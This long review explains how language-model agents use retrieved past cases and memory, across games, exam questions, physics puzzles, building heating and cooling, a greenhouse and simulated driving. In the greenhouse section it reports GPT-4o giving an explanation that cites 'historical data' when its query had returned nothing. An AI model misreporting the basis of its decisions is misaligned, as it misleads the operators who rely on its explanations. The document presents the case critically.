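Each case records one move, with the board before it, the action and the result. A single move is enough because the right choice depends only on the current board. Before each move, a program retrieves the eight most similar cases by cosine similarity, about half from games with a positive result and half from the rest.

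Individual moves in a board game are hard to judge because the result is known only at the end. Rada and Lisý first adapted Memento, the case-based agent described earlier, by labelling every move with the final result of its game. This version never drew a game, mostly because it made illegal moves or gave answers that the program could not read. A repaired version, called Baseline, used strict message formats and removed duplicate cases. It could play properly, but it still recorded every move in a lost game as bad. If the agent made three sound moves and then failed to block a winning line, it stored all four as mistakes.

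REAPER adds a reflection step. After each game, the model reads the whole trajectory and judges whether each move was sound at the time and whether it helped or hurt the result. A sound move from a lost game can then appear in later prompts as an example to follow. GPT-5 nano makes these judgements itself rather than taking them from the perfect player, so some may be wrong.

The last component turns the judged moves into about twenty general rules, which go into every prompt alongside the retrieved cases. The rules must not refer to specific board positions, so they can apply to boards the agent has never seen. The model rewrites the whole set after each round of learning and can drop a rule that new games contradict.

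Each run had five learning epochs. In each epoch, the agent played 20 games to learn from, then 50 test games with its store frozen. Each final draw rate was calculated from 500 test games, because each version had ten runs.

| Version | Draw rate |
|---|---|
| Direct adaptation of Memento | 0% |
| Baseline | 81.8% |
| With reflection | 82.6% |
| With reflection and rules | 86.8% |

Reflection alone added 0.8 points, or about four games in 500. The rules added another 4.2 points and raised the share of optimal moves from 95.9% to 97.0%. Rada and Lisý report p-values of 0.039 for the effect of the rules on draws and 0.018 for the full system against Baseline, both from one-sided tests. Two-sided tests would double these values, putting the effect of the rules just above the usual 5% threshold. Even so, most of the gain came from condensed lessons, which agents often disregard, according to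 Zhao and colleagues.

All four versions retrieve cases, so the table does not show how much retrieval contributes. GPT-5 nano, called once per move with no cases and at the same reasoning effort, chose an optimal move 84.3% of the time, 12.7 points below the full system. Part of that gap may come from REAPER's planning loop, which lets the model split a decision into subtasks before answering. Longer reasoning does not explain the gap, because by the end of training the full system used fewer tokens per move than the single call.

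The experiment provides less evidence about consistency. Each of the ten runs built its own store from its own games, but Rada and Lisý report only average scores with intervals, not how often the agent chose the same move in the same position.

### Raw boards and written descriptions as keys

REAPER normally uses the text of the board as its retrieval key. When a position comes up again, its text is identical to the stored text, so the encoder produces the same vector, the cosine similarity is 1, and the stored case ranks first. Rada and Lisý found that when a position was already in the store, the agent retrieved it effectively 100% of the time.

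The next key was meant to be smarter. Before each search, the model wrote a short description of the position, and the program encoded that description instead of the board. But a model can describe the same board differently. It might write "X holds the centre and threatens the left column" in one game and "O must block on the left" in another. These descriptions have different vectors, and descriptions of other boards may be closer to the new one, which can push the right case out of the top eight.

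With descriptions instead of raw boards, the agent no longer found every stored position, and its draw rate levelled off lower, whether or not it also had rules. Rada and Lisý report only that the retrieval rate was below 100%, so it is unclear whether a small loss in retrieval was enough to cause the worse play.

Descriptions were supposed to help when the same position is written in different ways, for instance with other symbols for X and O. In this test, the board always had the same format, so the descriptions could not provide that benefit. They also required an extra model call on every move.

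Raw text is a poor retrieval key when different problems are described in almost the same words. Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* with simulated physics puzzles, in which an agent places a red ball so that it sets other objects moving towards a goal. Puzzles of one type share their instructions and object names and differ only in layout. When the team encoded the full text, the average cosine similarity between two puzzles was 0.9994, with a standard deviation of 0.0003, so the ranking was mostly noise. They changed the key to include only the coordinates, sizes and distances that vary. Driving poses a similar problem, since traffic situations hardly ever repeat exactly.

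### Exam questions marked only right or wrong

Exam questions can also come close to repeating, for example when several of them refer to the same passage. Yin and Leake, in *Capturing LLM Cases for RAG Reuse*, tested this on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions. They used 687 history questions, 750 science questions and 548 mathematics questions, all at high-school level. Their system starts with an empty store and works through each subject in order:

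1. It encodes the new question and finds the nearest earlier question by straight-line distance.
2. It places that question in the prompt, along with the model's earlier answer and the feedback on it.
3. The model answers the new question, and the program tells it only whether the answer is correct.
4. If the answer is wrong, the model writes an explanation of why. The whole exchange then goes into the store.

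In a second version, a model that answers wrongly gets another attempt. This version stores only exchanges that end in a correct answer. In both versions, only the first answer counts towards accuracy.

In one stored exchange, gpt-4.1-nano was asked which twentieth-century position most resembled a passage from President Andrew Johnson's veto of the Reconstruction Acts. It first chose the wrong answer, then corrected itself. The model was later asked which president had written the passage. It correctly chose Johnson when the stored exchange was in the prompt, but chose Andrew Jackson when it was not. The model could not copy the stored answer because the questions were different, but the earlier analysis of the passage was still useful.

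Each cell below gives the percentage correct with no stored cases, with the first version and with the second.

| Model | History | Science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 78.6 / 80.3 / 81.2 | 66.9 / 64.3 / 71.9 | 61.9 / 62.8 / 64.1 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 82.1 / 85.0 / 83.7 | 83.3 / 85.6 / 88.1 | 83.0 / 87.4 / 90.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.9 / 82.1 / 81.8 | 67.5 / 68.4 / 70.7 | 58.0 / 60.9 / 63.9 |
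| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.1 / 90.5 / 90.0 | 86.5 / 86.5 / 87.1 | 82.3 / 82.5 / 82.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 88.8 / 90.4 / 89.4 | 89.6 / 89.6 / 89.9 | 89.8 / 90.7 / 91.6 |
| phi-4 | 88.2 / 88.9 / 88.7 | 91.6 / 91.1 / 91.2 | 78.8 / 90.9 / 91.1 |

The first version beat the no-memory baseline in 14 of the 18 comparisons, but the difference was statistically significant in only four. The average gain was 1.9 points, or 1.3 without phi-4's 12.1-point gain in mathematics. Average science scores barely changed. These gains are modest for a system that is told after every question whether its answer was right, since few systems in ordinary use get that feedback.

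Yin and Leake did not test a random earlier question in place of the nearest one, so some of the gain, including phi-4's, may come from having any worked example in the prompt.

The averages hide some negative transfer. On history, gpt-4.1-nano with the second version correctly answered 23 questions that it had missed without cases, but its total rose by only 11. It must therefore have missed 12 questions that it had answered correctly without cases, though some of those changes may be random variation between runs.

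Yin and Leake propose that stored cases could also make a model's answers more consistent by steering it towards solutions like those it gave before, but they did not measure consistency in these experiments.

### A success next to a failure

The second version was less accurate than the first in six comparisons, five of them in history, although none of the drops was significant. Yin and Leake suggest that the longer exchanges may have misled the models, or that the store may have lost some useful failures. Their experiment cannot separate these explanations because the second version changed both the length of the exchanges and the failures in the store.

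Failures are worth keeping because comparing one with a success on a similar problem narrows down what made the difference. Nasvytis, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *CORE* that an attempt can succeed for subtle reasons and fail for many. In their system, the model writes a short lesson from a failure and a similar success, and the lesson enters the store only if the model can then solve the failed problem with its help. The model gets only one try, so if it already solves that problem half the time, a useless lesson has an even chance of getting in.

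Chandra and colleagues tested a simpler baseline called episodic RAG. For each new puzzle, it retrieves the most similar successful attempt and the most similar failed one, labels them SUCCESS and FAILURE, and puts both in the prompt. The model is told to use the success as a template where the layout matches and to avoid repeating the failure. The table shows how many of 50 new puzzles Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved on the two hardest types. Each method with a lasting store had first collected experience on 51 other puzzles.

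| Method | Earlier experience in the prompt | Catapult | Pass the parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | None | 11.0% | 20.0% |
| Reflexion | The model's notes on its failed first try at the same puzzle | 21.3% | 32.0% |
| MemRL | Up to three attempts, chosen by similarity and past usefulness | 49.0% | 46.0% |
| Episodic RAG | One success and one failure | 62.9% | 60.0% |
| HExA | Skills and common mistakes condensed from many attempts | 82.7% | 96.0% |

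The labelled pair raised the solve rate by 52 points on one type and 40 on the other, far more than stored cases did for tic-tac-toe or exam questions. Condensed lessons did even better, and on the catapult puzzles they took up about a third as much of the prompt.

The pair was less reliable with small models. It lowered Qwen2.5-7B's solve rate from 63.3% to 42.7% on an easier type of puzzle, but raised it from 12.0% to 18.7% on another. A 3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with the pair on both types, though those drops are within the variation between runs. Chandra and colleagues think that small models copy placements that do not fit the new layout, and that long transcripts leave them less room to reason about the current puzzle.

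In mazes, the pair helped on the first attempt but hurt on the third. The open model gpt-oss-120b had three attempts at each maze, with access to its own earlier attempts. Adding the pair to the prompt raised its success rate on the first attempt from 24.4% to 41.0%, but lowered it on the third from 61.0% to 54.9%. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern. Attempts at other mazes are useful when the model has no information about the current one, but they may later distract it from its own earlier attempts.

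None of these tests removes the failure from the pair, so they do not show what the failure adds. The nearest evidence comes from HExA, which stores skills and mistakes separately. On one type of puzzle, Qwen2.5-7B solved 50.0% with both, 46.0% with skills alone and 17.3% with mistakes alone, compared with 12.0% with neither. On an easier type, it solved 74.8% with mistakes alone, close to the 76.9% with both. Stored mistakes seem to be enough when the model keeps making the same simple errors, but not when it lacks a strategy it needs.

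A past case labelled as a success can also mislead the model. In one pass-the-parcel puzzle, Claude copied the ball's position from a retrieved success, although the basket was 0.36 units further left than in that case. It used all 25 turns without solving the puzzle. HExA's prompt for the same puzzle included a rule for placing the ball half a unit to the left of the basket, wherever the basket was. With that prompt, Claude kept the half-unit offset, adjusted the ball's height, and solved the puzzle on its fourth placement.

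## Heating and cooling buildings from earlier examples

The right valve setting for a cold room varies between buildings, because rooms lose heat at different rates and heaters differ in power. Examples from one well-run building might therefore teach a language model sound control, or only settings that are wrong for another building. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-Trained Large Language Models for Industrial Control*, tested this by changing where the examples came from, using GPT-4, one of the strongest models of its day but far weaker than current ones. The later building studies described below do not repeat the comparison, so it is still the most direct evidence on the question.

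### GPT-4 at the valves of a simulated office

GPT-4 controlled the heating and cooling of a simulated medium-sized office in the climate of International Falls, Minnesota, using the building simulator BEAR. At each step, it received the temperature of every room, the outside and ground temperatures, the sunlight and the heat given off by occupants, and it returned one valve setting per room. The simulator applied the settings and calculated the new temperatures, which went into the next prompt. A run lasted 240 steps, or ten simulated days, with a target of 22 °C in every room.

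The score, called the reward, rises when the valves are less open and when the rooms are closer to the target:

$$R = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|a_i|\right) + \alpha\left(1 - \frac{1}{22\,n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(t_i - 22)^2\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of rooms, *tᵢ* is the temperature of room *i*, and *aᵢ* is its valve setting, from −1 for full cooling to 1 for full heating. The weight α sets how much comfort counts relative to energy. Suppose four rooms are at 21, 20, 23 and 19 °C, with their valves 95%, 90%, 72% and 68% open. The energy part is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 and the comfort part is 1 − 15/88 = 0.83, so with α = 1 the reward is 1.02. If the temperatures stay the same, a reward 0.1 higher means the valves are on average ten percentage points less open.

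The prompt could hold three kinds of example:

- Recent local history: GPT-4's own latest steps in the building it was controlling.
- Nearest expert examples: records from expert controllers, chosen at each step by nearest-neighbour retrieval.
- Cluster centres: a few expert records picked for variety, by sorting the whole collection into groups and taking the record closest to the middle of each. These stayed the same throughout a run.

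The experts were control programs that Song and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. They trained a separate controller for each combination of building and climate, each for 100 million steps, and then recorded its decisions.

### Expert examples against recent local history

In the main comparison, all expert examples came from other buildings in other climates. The table gives the average reward over five runs, followed by the standard deviation.

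| Examples in the prompt | Two | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent local history | 1.15 ± 0.04 | 1.23 ± 0.01 | 1.21 ± 0.03 |
| Cluster centres | 0.85 ± 0.17 | 1.07 ± 0.09 | 0.90 ± 0.05 |
| Nearest expert examples | 0.51 ± 0.11 | 0.86 ± 0.04 | 0.92 ± 0.04 |

With no examples, GPT-4 scored a reward of 1.01 ± 0.08. Retrieved expert examples lowered the reward at every number tried (negative transfer), and using two examples halved it. Four steps of local history raised the reward to 1.23, about the same as the 1.21 scored by a reinforcement-learning controller trained for this office and climate. The ceiling was about 1.35, scored by a controller that planned ahead using the true outside temperatures for the next ten steps.

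Song and colleagues also tested GPT-4 without examples while varying the rest of the prompt. It scored 1.01 with neither a task description nor two rules of thumb about valves, 1.04 with the rules, 1.12 with the description and 1.07 with both. The first score and its spread exactly match the no-example baseline in the main comparison, so that baseline may have lacked text that the other prompts contained. Compared with the best score here, the gain from local history shrinks from 0.22 to 0.11 and the harm from expert examples grows. Elsewhere, rounding every number to an integer had a similar effect to changing the wording, and raised the score by 0.09.

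Local history differed from the expert examples in how its steps were chosen and ordered, as well as in their source. The program took the latest steps without searching for similar ones, but the latest steps nearly always have similar weather and room temperatures. They also run in sequence, so GPT-4 could see what its last settings had done. The best result in the experiment therefore came from a short queue of recent steps, without similarity search.

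The search may have worked badly because it compared whole descriptions of the building and its current state, which share most of their wording and differ in a few numbers. Chandra and colleagues found that an encoder could barely distinguish their physics puzzles when they were described in such text. When Song and colleagues filled the prompt with eight expert examples drawn at random, GPT-4 scored 0.88 ± 0.12, barely below the 0.92 for the eight nearest. The random examples came from a different collection, which could include records from the target office, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the search added little.

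### Why an expert's setting can be wrong next door

Two rooms at the same temperature can need different valve settings, as an invented example shows. Both rooms are at 22 °C while it is −8 °C outside, a difference of 30 degrees, and each has a 5,000-watt heater. The first room loses 100 watts per degree of difference, or 3,000 watts in all, so an expert holds its valve at 60%. The second is better insulated and loses 50 watts per degree, so it needs only 1,500 watts and a valve at 30%.

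A program searching for a case to help with the second room finds the first room's record, which has the same indoor and outdoor temperatures, an expert controller and an excellent result. Copying its 60% valve setting supplies twice the heat that the second room loses, so the room becomes too warm. The expert may have few records to help with the next decision, because its own room never got that warm. The first room is a mismatched case because the search key contains no measure of heat loss. A record from the second room is more useful, even if the action was poor. If the room warmed up from 22 °C with the valve at 40%, the model can infer that the valve should be set lower.

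Song and colleagues give the same general explanation. They plotted the expert settings and found that the settings differed between buildings in the same weather and between climates in the same building.

Another of their tests fits less well. They kept two steps of local history in the prompt, added two cluster centres and the four nearest expert examples, and varied the collection those six came from.

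| Source of the six expert examples | Reward |
|---|---|
| Other buildings in other climates | 1.16 ± 0.04 |
| The same, plus the target building in other climates | 1.18 ± 0.04 |
| The same as the first row, plus other buildings in the target climate | 1.17 ± 0.05 |
| All three buildings in all four climates, including the target | 1.20 ± 0.02 |
| Only the target building in the target climate | 1.09 ± 0.02 |

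GPT-4 scored 1.15 with only two steps of local history, so the six expert examples in the first four rows made little difference either way. In the last row, it did worse with records of an expert running this exact office in this climate than with records from elsewhere or with its own two steps alone. This is puzzling, because those records ought to be the most useful. Over five runs each, the gaps of 0.06 and 0.07 are larger than chance would readily produce given the spreads.

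Song and colleagues offer no explanation. The retrieval key names the building type and the climate, so the four nearest examples may well have come from the target office in the fourth row too. If so, the last two rows differ mainly in their two cluster centres, which came from a dozen scenarios in one row and a single scenario in the other. Two contrasting examples might show GPT-4 how settings change with conditions, while two similar ones might lead it to copy them. A good expert's records may also contain too few recoveries to help a weaker controller that has already let a room's temperature drift. Neither idea has been tested, but the result rules out the explanation that expert examples fail only because they come from the wrong building.

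Adding two cluster centres and two expert examples to four local steps did not improve the score, which was 1.20 with them and 1.23 without. But local steps do seem to limit the harm from poor examples. Four expert examples from elsewhere scored 0.86 on their own and 1.16 when combined with two local steps and two cluster centres.

### Comments on what each action did

Each example in these prompts normally included a comment that a program wrote from a template. The comment listed the room temperatures that followed the action and any errors, such as a setting for Room 1 that should have been lower because the room ended up above the target. In the mixed prompt with examples from other buildings and climates, the comments raised the reward from 0.99 to 1.16. Without comments, those eight examples were no better than leaving their space in the prompt empty.

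The comments combine an outcome with a correction, and the test does not show which of the two helped. The outcome shows how a room responded to a setting. The correction is closer to a general lesson, since every example repeats the rule that a room that is too warm should be heated less. A developer copying the method would need to know whether the outcome alone is enough, because recording the resulting temperature takes no extra effort, while writing a correction requires someone to know the right direction for the task.

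Song and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to assess the examples before choosing its settings. This lowered the reward to 0.59, with a spread of 0.32 between runs, the largest among the GPT-4 configurations they tested. Combining GPT-4's assessment with the template comments gave a reward of 1.11, still lower than with the template comments alone. The researchers suspect that their one-sentence instruction was too crude. REAPER, the tic-tac-toe agent, gained a little from judging its own past moves, but it judged them after each game, when it knew the result, and used a much later model.

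### Spread over five runs

Examples seem to affect how much results vary between runs, as well as the average. The standard deviation between runs was 0.01 with four steps of local history, compared with 0.08 with no examples. Results were this stable even though each run produced its own history and so used different examples. Results with the four expert examples also seemed steadier than with no examples, with a standard deviation of 0.04, but their average was lower. As with the refund rulings, examples can make a model more predictable but less accurate.

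If rewards are roughly normally distributed, a standard deviation of 0.04 measured from five runs is compatible with a true value from about 0.02 to 0.12. Five runs are therefore enough to distinguish 0.01 from 0.08, but not 0.04 from 0.08. One of the mixed settings appears in two tables with the same average but different standard deviations, 0.04 and 0.02.

When the team added random noise with a standard deviation of two degrees to the outside temperature, the reinforcement-learning controller's score fell from 1.21 to 1.07, while the score for GPT-4 with the mixed prompt fell only from 1.16 to 1.15. The trained controller had learned its office so precisely that it performed worse when the conditions changed.

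### Archived data in a small greenhouse

Simulators leave out much of what goes wrong with real equipment. In *Large Language Models for Control*, Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025) gave GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, control of a physical box of 50 by 50 by 60 centimetres with a plant inside. The model had to follow a changing target temperature by setting a 100-watt heater in steps of 5% and switching a fan on or off.

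They compared three arrangements. In the first, the model had only the target, the current temperature and the temperature outside the box. In the second, it could also query a database of earlier experiments, including a run under model predictive control, a standard method that simulates several steps ahead and applies the first setting of the best plan. In the third, it could test settings on a predictive model of the greenhouse before choosing one.

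All three approaches followed the target, and none was best at everything. The version with archived data and the version whose predictive model was a neural network trained on past readings had the lowest tracking errors. The bare model did nearly as well when its prompt told it to use the fan as little as possible. Versions with other predictive models had middling errors. Rasheed and colleagues conclude that adding archived data or a predictive model mostly changed the style of control. With archived data, GPT-4o tended to repeat settings that had worked before and more often ran the heater near fully on or fully off.

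One logged decision shows how the model used the archive. The box was at 27.1 °C and the target was 27.34 °C. GPT-4o found the start and end times of the earlier run and fetched its temperatures, heater settings and fan states. The closest temperature in the published sample of the results, 27.30 °C, came with the heater at 100%. Copying that setting would have overheated the box. GPT-4o sensibly chose 30%, explaining that the earlier run had used higher settings for larger temperature rises. But the query had not fetched the earlier run's target, which would show why the heater was at full power at 27.30 °C.

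A second decision went worse because the query for the temperature records failed. The box was at 28.4 °C and the target was 31.0 °C. GPT-4o, which received no past cases, set the heater to 75% but also turned on the fan, which cools the box. Its explanation still cited "historical data". Rasheed and colleagues note that the log of retrieved evidence makes the failure easy to see. An operator who read only the explanation would have believed that the decision was based on past cases, so such a controller should record what the search returned and preferably switch to a fixed rule when it returns nothing.

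A companion paper on the same greenhouse, *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (2025), compares the language model with conventional methods. It describes model predictive control as robust and predictable, and the language model as useful mainly for flexible interaction between people and the controller.

### Retrieval in larger buildings

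Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) published up to March 2026. They judged that none of the uses were ready for routine operation, three were close and 63 were still at the research stage. Of the 15 studies on control, 12 used only simulation.

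The exception is *Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025), which reports a trial in a working office with real occupants. The model chose the temperature settings from prompts that combined sensor readings, occupants' comments on their comfort and historical context. The system used up to 47.92% less energy than the building's usual operation. According to Neubauer and colleagues, the trial covered two periods totalling about seven and a half weeks. Because the trial compared the whole system with usual operation, it cannot show how much of the saving came from the historical context.

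Co-LLM, a controller for a hospital's cooling plant, retrieves information to improve its decisions. It saved 1.9% more energy than an expert policy, but this gain is small and the comparison does not isolate the effect of retrieval. Neubauer and colleagues found that the evaluation took place in a simulation calibrated to the plant, although Co-LLM's developers call the work a field study. Co-LLM needed about two seconds per decision, which is fast enough to switch large chillers every few minutes but too slow for the fastest control loops.

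DARLIN, a controller that Ko and Jain introduced in 2025, mainly retrieves documents rather than past cases. It searches 5,092 research papers, has a language model summarise the relevant passages, and uses the summary and the building's current state to choose temperature settings. In *ThermoLLM*, Bhatt, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran DARLIN to compare it with their own controller, which receives the last ten steps of the building's operation (two and a half hours) and a structured description of how its rooms, sensors and equipment connect. They cite Song and colleagues' finding that local history was more useful than generic demonstrations.

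Both controllers used the same OpenAI model, with its temperature parameter at 0. Each ran a simulated five-zone office through the same June week in Arizona five times.

| | DARLIN | ThermoLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use (kWh) | 335.04 ± 35.61 | 304.80 ± 0.27 |
| Occupied readings outside the comfort range (%) | 11.76 ± 2.10 | 9.11 ± 0.36 |

ThermoLLM was slightly better on average and much more repeatable. The standard deviation of DARLIN's energy use was more than a tenth of its average, while ThermoLLM's was less than a thousandth of its average. Bhatt and colleagues attribute the difference to DARLIN's summaries, which its model rewrites at every step and which vary in content and quality. One different summary on Monday morning can alter the rest of the week. ThermoLLM's prompt varies less because it keeps the same structure and contains measurements.

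This result can't be credited to the ten steps of history alone. ThermoLLM also gives the model a description of the building and has it write a plan for the next 75 minutes, of which only the first 15 are carried out. Bhatt and colleagues do not test the controller without the history or without the description. In single-week tests in other places and seasons, DARLIN used less energy than ThermoLLM in New York in June and in Arizona in January, but with more discomfort. The experiment does show that text assembled by a language model can itself be a large source of inconsistency, even when the model that makes the decision has its randomness turned down.

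### GPT-5 without stored examples

Song and colleagues' comparison does not show how much a stronger model needs examples. In *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Shioda, Terashima and Nagai (2026) let GPT-5 run the cooling of a simulated four-zone office in Tokyo over five summer weekdays. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, so it is much newer than GPT-4 but well behind the best models of late 2026.

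Every five minutes, GPT-5 set seven controls: four zone air dampers, the outdoor-air damper, the chilled-water valve and the fan. Its prompt described the equipment and the main trade-offs, and gave the current readings, their latest changes and the previous action. The prompt contained no stored cases or expert demonstrations, and the model had not been trained on this building. The previous action and the latest changes did provide one step of local history, the smallest useful amount of the information that had helped GPT-4.

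The comparison below includes a rule-based controller built on an industry guideline and a reinforcement-learning controller trained on this building for 10,000 simulated episodes. GPT-5's figures are ranges over three runs.

| Controller | Electricity (kWh) | Time within 25–27 °C | Time at or below 1,000 ppm CO₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 417.2 | 90.1% | 97.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 398.6 | 97.6% | 99.98% |
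| GPT-5 | 386.5–388.8 | 97.2–97.5% | 92.7–95.0% |

GPT-5 used 6.8% to 7.4% less electricity than the rule-based controller and kept the temperature in range more often. Part of the saving probably came from ventilation. In the first run, GPT-5 drew in 7.8% less outdoor air, and cooling hot outdoor air takes a lot of electricity. GPT-5's prompt allowed carbon dioxide to reach 1,050 parts per million, while the rule-based controller's target was 950, so the two had slightly different goals. The reinforcement-learning controller saved less electricity than GPT-5 but did better than the rule-based controller on every measure of temperature and air quality.

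Total electricity use varied by only about 0.6% across the three runs, but GPT-5 divided the work between fan and pump differently from run to run, which a test of total energy alone would have missed. Three runs in one simulated week are also weak evidence of reliability. Shioda and colleagues did not run GPT-5 with past cases in the prompt, so the experiment does not show whether such cases would have helped or hurt performance.

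The team gave the same prompt to gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller OpenAI model that a building owner could run on site. It used 5.6% more electricity than the rules and kept the temperature in range only 83% of the time. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly tried to work out what a setting would do and wrote "Hard to know." GPT-5, by contrast, sometimes forecast the result before acting. At 09:20 in one run, it predicted that five minutes later the first zone would be at 25.8 to 26.0 °C with carbon dioxide below 1,000 parts per million. The simulator then gave 25.82 °C and 991 parts per million.

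Shioda and colleagues tested this ability separately by asking both models how a change in one control would alter the next readings. GPT-5 recovered the effect for three of the four pairs of control and reading. The small model could not do so, either before or after further training in which it generated 12,800 answers and the simulator scored the valid ones. The training did not improve its control of the building either. It lacked knowledge of how this building responds to each control, which GPT-4 had obtained from a few recent steps. A longer record of the building's own responses would be the obvious next addition to its prompt.

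## Simulated driving with a store of past situations

Some of the largest reported gains from retrieved cases come from simulated driving. A single badly matched case can end a run there, because a car that changes lane into another car can't correct the mistake minutes later, as a controller that overheats a room can. Jia and Li tested such gains unusually strictly and found that they depended on which practice drives had filled the store. A page of irrelevant text also led to fewer collisions than the retrieved cases did.

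### Early reports of large gains

In *DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 drove on a simulated four-lane motorway. Once a second, a program described the positions, speeds and accelerations of nearby cars in words, and the model picked one of five actions: speed up, slow down, keep going, change lane left or change lane right. A run succeeded if the car lasted 30 decisions without a collision. The system also used the description to retrieve similar stored cases, each of which paired a description with the reasoning behind a good decision. Wen and colleagues wrote the first five cases by hand. After a crash, GPT-4 looked for the mistake, and the system stored its corrected reasoning.

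Without past cases in the prompt, GPT-3.5's median run lasted fewer than five decisions. With 40 cases in the store, the median rose to 25 decisions when the prompt included one retrieved case and 27 when it included three. With five, the car completed almost every run. Each setting had only ten runs. The prompt without cases also had no worked example of how to reason about traffic, so part of the gain may come from having any such example, similar or not. In a separate comparison, DiLu completed 70% of runs on four lanes, about the same as a reinforcement-learning program trained for 600,000 episodes. In denser five-lane traffic, DiLu completed 35%.

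In *LimSim++*, Fu, Lei and colleagues (2024) raised GPT-3.5's success rate from 50% to 100% by retrieving three cases at a time from a store of ten. A driving score that combines comfort, efficiency and safety rose from 64.74 to 89.22. But the cases were experts' corrections of mistakes the model had made in the previous experiment, which used a single route. The model probably drove the same route again with the corrections in its prompt. The result shows that the model could use corrections, but it is much weaker evidence that they would help on roads it had not driven.

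Fang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interactive and Learnable Cooperative Driving Automation*, used GPT-4o mini to control four cars that share their intentions. With two retrieved cases, their system, CoDrivingLLM, raised its success rate from 78% to 90% at a motorway merge and from 75% to 85% at an intersection. With five cases, both rates slipped a little. Fang and colleagues suspect that repetitive or low-value cases crowded the prompt and distracted the model from the current traffic. They report 20 runs per setting, so the gain at the merge amounts to two or three runs. (A rate of 78% is not even possible with 20 runs, so either the rate or the number of runs must be slightly off.)

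None of the three teams refilled the store with a second sample of the same kind of experience, and none compared the cases with irrelevant text of the same length.

### One driver and ten stores

Jia and Li changed only the memory and kept the language model, scene descriptions and basic instructions the same. They used HighwayEnv, the same simulator that DiLu used. It supplies exact positions and speeds instead of camera images. The driver in all the main comparisons was gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, which made one decision a second. In the main task, the car drives along a motorway with a merging ramp, and the run ends when the car passes the ramp, crashes or runs out of time.

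Jia and Li build ten stores for each memory, each from a different warm-up set of eight practice drives. They then freeze each store and test it on 100 other drives. Every version starts from the same 100 traffic situations, so Jia and Li can compare results drive by drive. The no-memory baseline needs no warm-up, so one baseline result serves as the comparison for all ten stores.

The main comparison is between two retrieval memories. One is a rebuilt version of DiLu's, which encodes the text of the current scene, finds the nearest stored scenes by cosine similarity and adds a corrected lesson after a crash. The other, Jia and Li's TG-Mem, stores a few seconds of traffic as a graph of which cars are ahead of or beside each other and how this changes each second. TG-Mem needs about twice as many calls to the model and four times as much text.

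Rebuilding someone else's system can distort a comparison. An early, faulty rebuild of the DiLu memory avoided collisions in only 37.5% of runs, which made TG-Mem look like a clear winner. After Jia and Li repaired it, the figure rose to 67%. They also rebuilt the memory from *RESPOND* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which is designed around a grid of risk levels surrounding the car. Their version avoided collisions in only 14% of runs, but it reproduced only about half of the original system's decisions, so the result does not count against RESPOND itself.

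### Results with the first warm-up set

The table gives the merge results for the first warm-up set. A drive is "safe and swift" if the car avoids a collision, finishes in time and does not drive much more slowly than the baseline.

| Added to the prompt | No collision | Safe and swift | Mean speed (m/s) | Tokens per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% | 40% | 24.2 | 210 |
| DiLu-style cases | 67% | 67% | 25.6 | 274 |
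| TG-Mem cases | 66% | 45% | 23.2 | 1,038 |
| The car's own last four scenes | 75% | 31% | 22.5 | 527 |
| Irrelevant filler | 80% | 29% | 22.3 | 1,037 |

Both retrieval memories beat the baseline by about 15 points, but individual drives changed in both directions. With DiLu-style cases, the model avoided a collision on 34 drives where the baseline crashed, and crashed on 18 where the baseline did not. For TG-Mem, the counts were 24 and 9. After correction for multiple comparisons, TG-Mem's gain was statistically significant (p = 0.041) and the DiLu-style gain narrowly missed significance (p = 0.073). The results from this warm-up set alone would be reasonable evidence in favour of memory.

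### The other nine warm-up sets

On the remaining nine sets, the collision-free rate ranged from 11% to 37% with DiLu-style cases and from 8% to 48% with TG-Mem, all below the baseline's 51%. Each memory therefore helped on one set out of ten and did significantly worse than the baseline on five. Averaged over all ten sets, adding either memory lowered the collision-free rate by about 20 points (95% interval 10 to 29 for the DiLu-style memory and 9 to 30 for TG-Mem).

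Chance is an unlikely explanation for such a lopsided result. If a memory were as likely to help as to hurt, each set would be like a coin toss, and the probability of at most one success in ten would be

$$\frac{\binom{10}{0} + \binom{10}{1}}{2^{10}} = \frac{1 + 10}{1024} \approx 0.011$$

Ten sets are enough to establish the direction of the average effect but give only a rough idea of its size.

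With the first two warm-up sets, the DiLu-style memory avoided collisions in 67% and 28% of runs. When Jia and Li increased the warm-up from eight drives to 40, the rates became 54% and 60%. This narrowed the gap between the stores from 39 points to 6, but neither new rate differed reliably from the rate with no memory.

### Irrelevant text and one sentence of advice

Jia and Li wrote an irrelevant filler passage with no driving advice, matched its length to TG-Mem's prompts, and told the model it could safely ignore the passage. With this filler, gpt-4o-mini avoided collisions in 80% of runs, 13 or 14 percentage points more than with either retrieval memory on its best warm-up set. Both differences are statistically significant.

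The wording of the filler mattered a lot, even though none of it was relevant. Other versions scored between 59% and 73%. Removing the note that the text was safe to ignore lowered the score by 5 points with one kind of content and 24 points with another. The spread between fillers was therefore larger than the gain from memory that Jia and Li set out to explain.

Filler seems to work by making the model brake earlier. It raised the share of early actions that were "slow down" from 33% to 45%, and early braking prevents collisions at this merge. Jia and Li do not know why irrelevant text has this effect. The benefits did not add up when they combined filler with DiLu-style cases. On the first warm-up set, the combination avoided collisions in at most 30% of runs, far fewer than either did alone.

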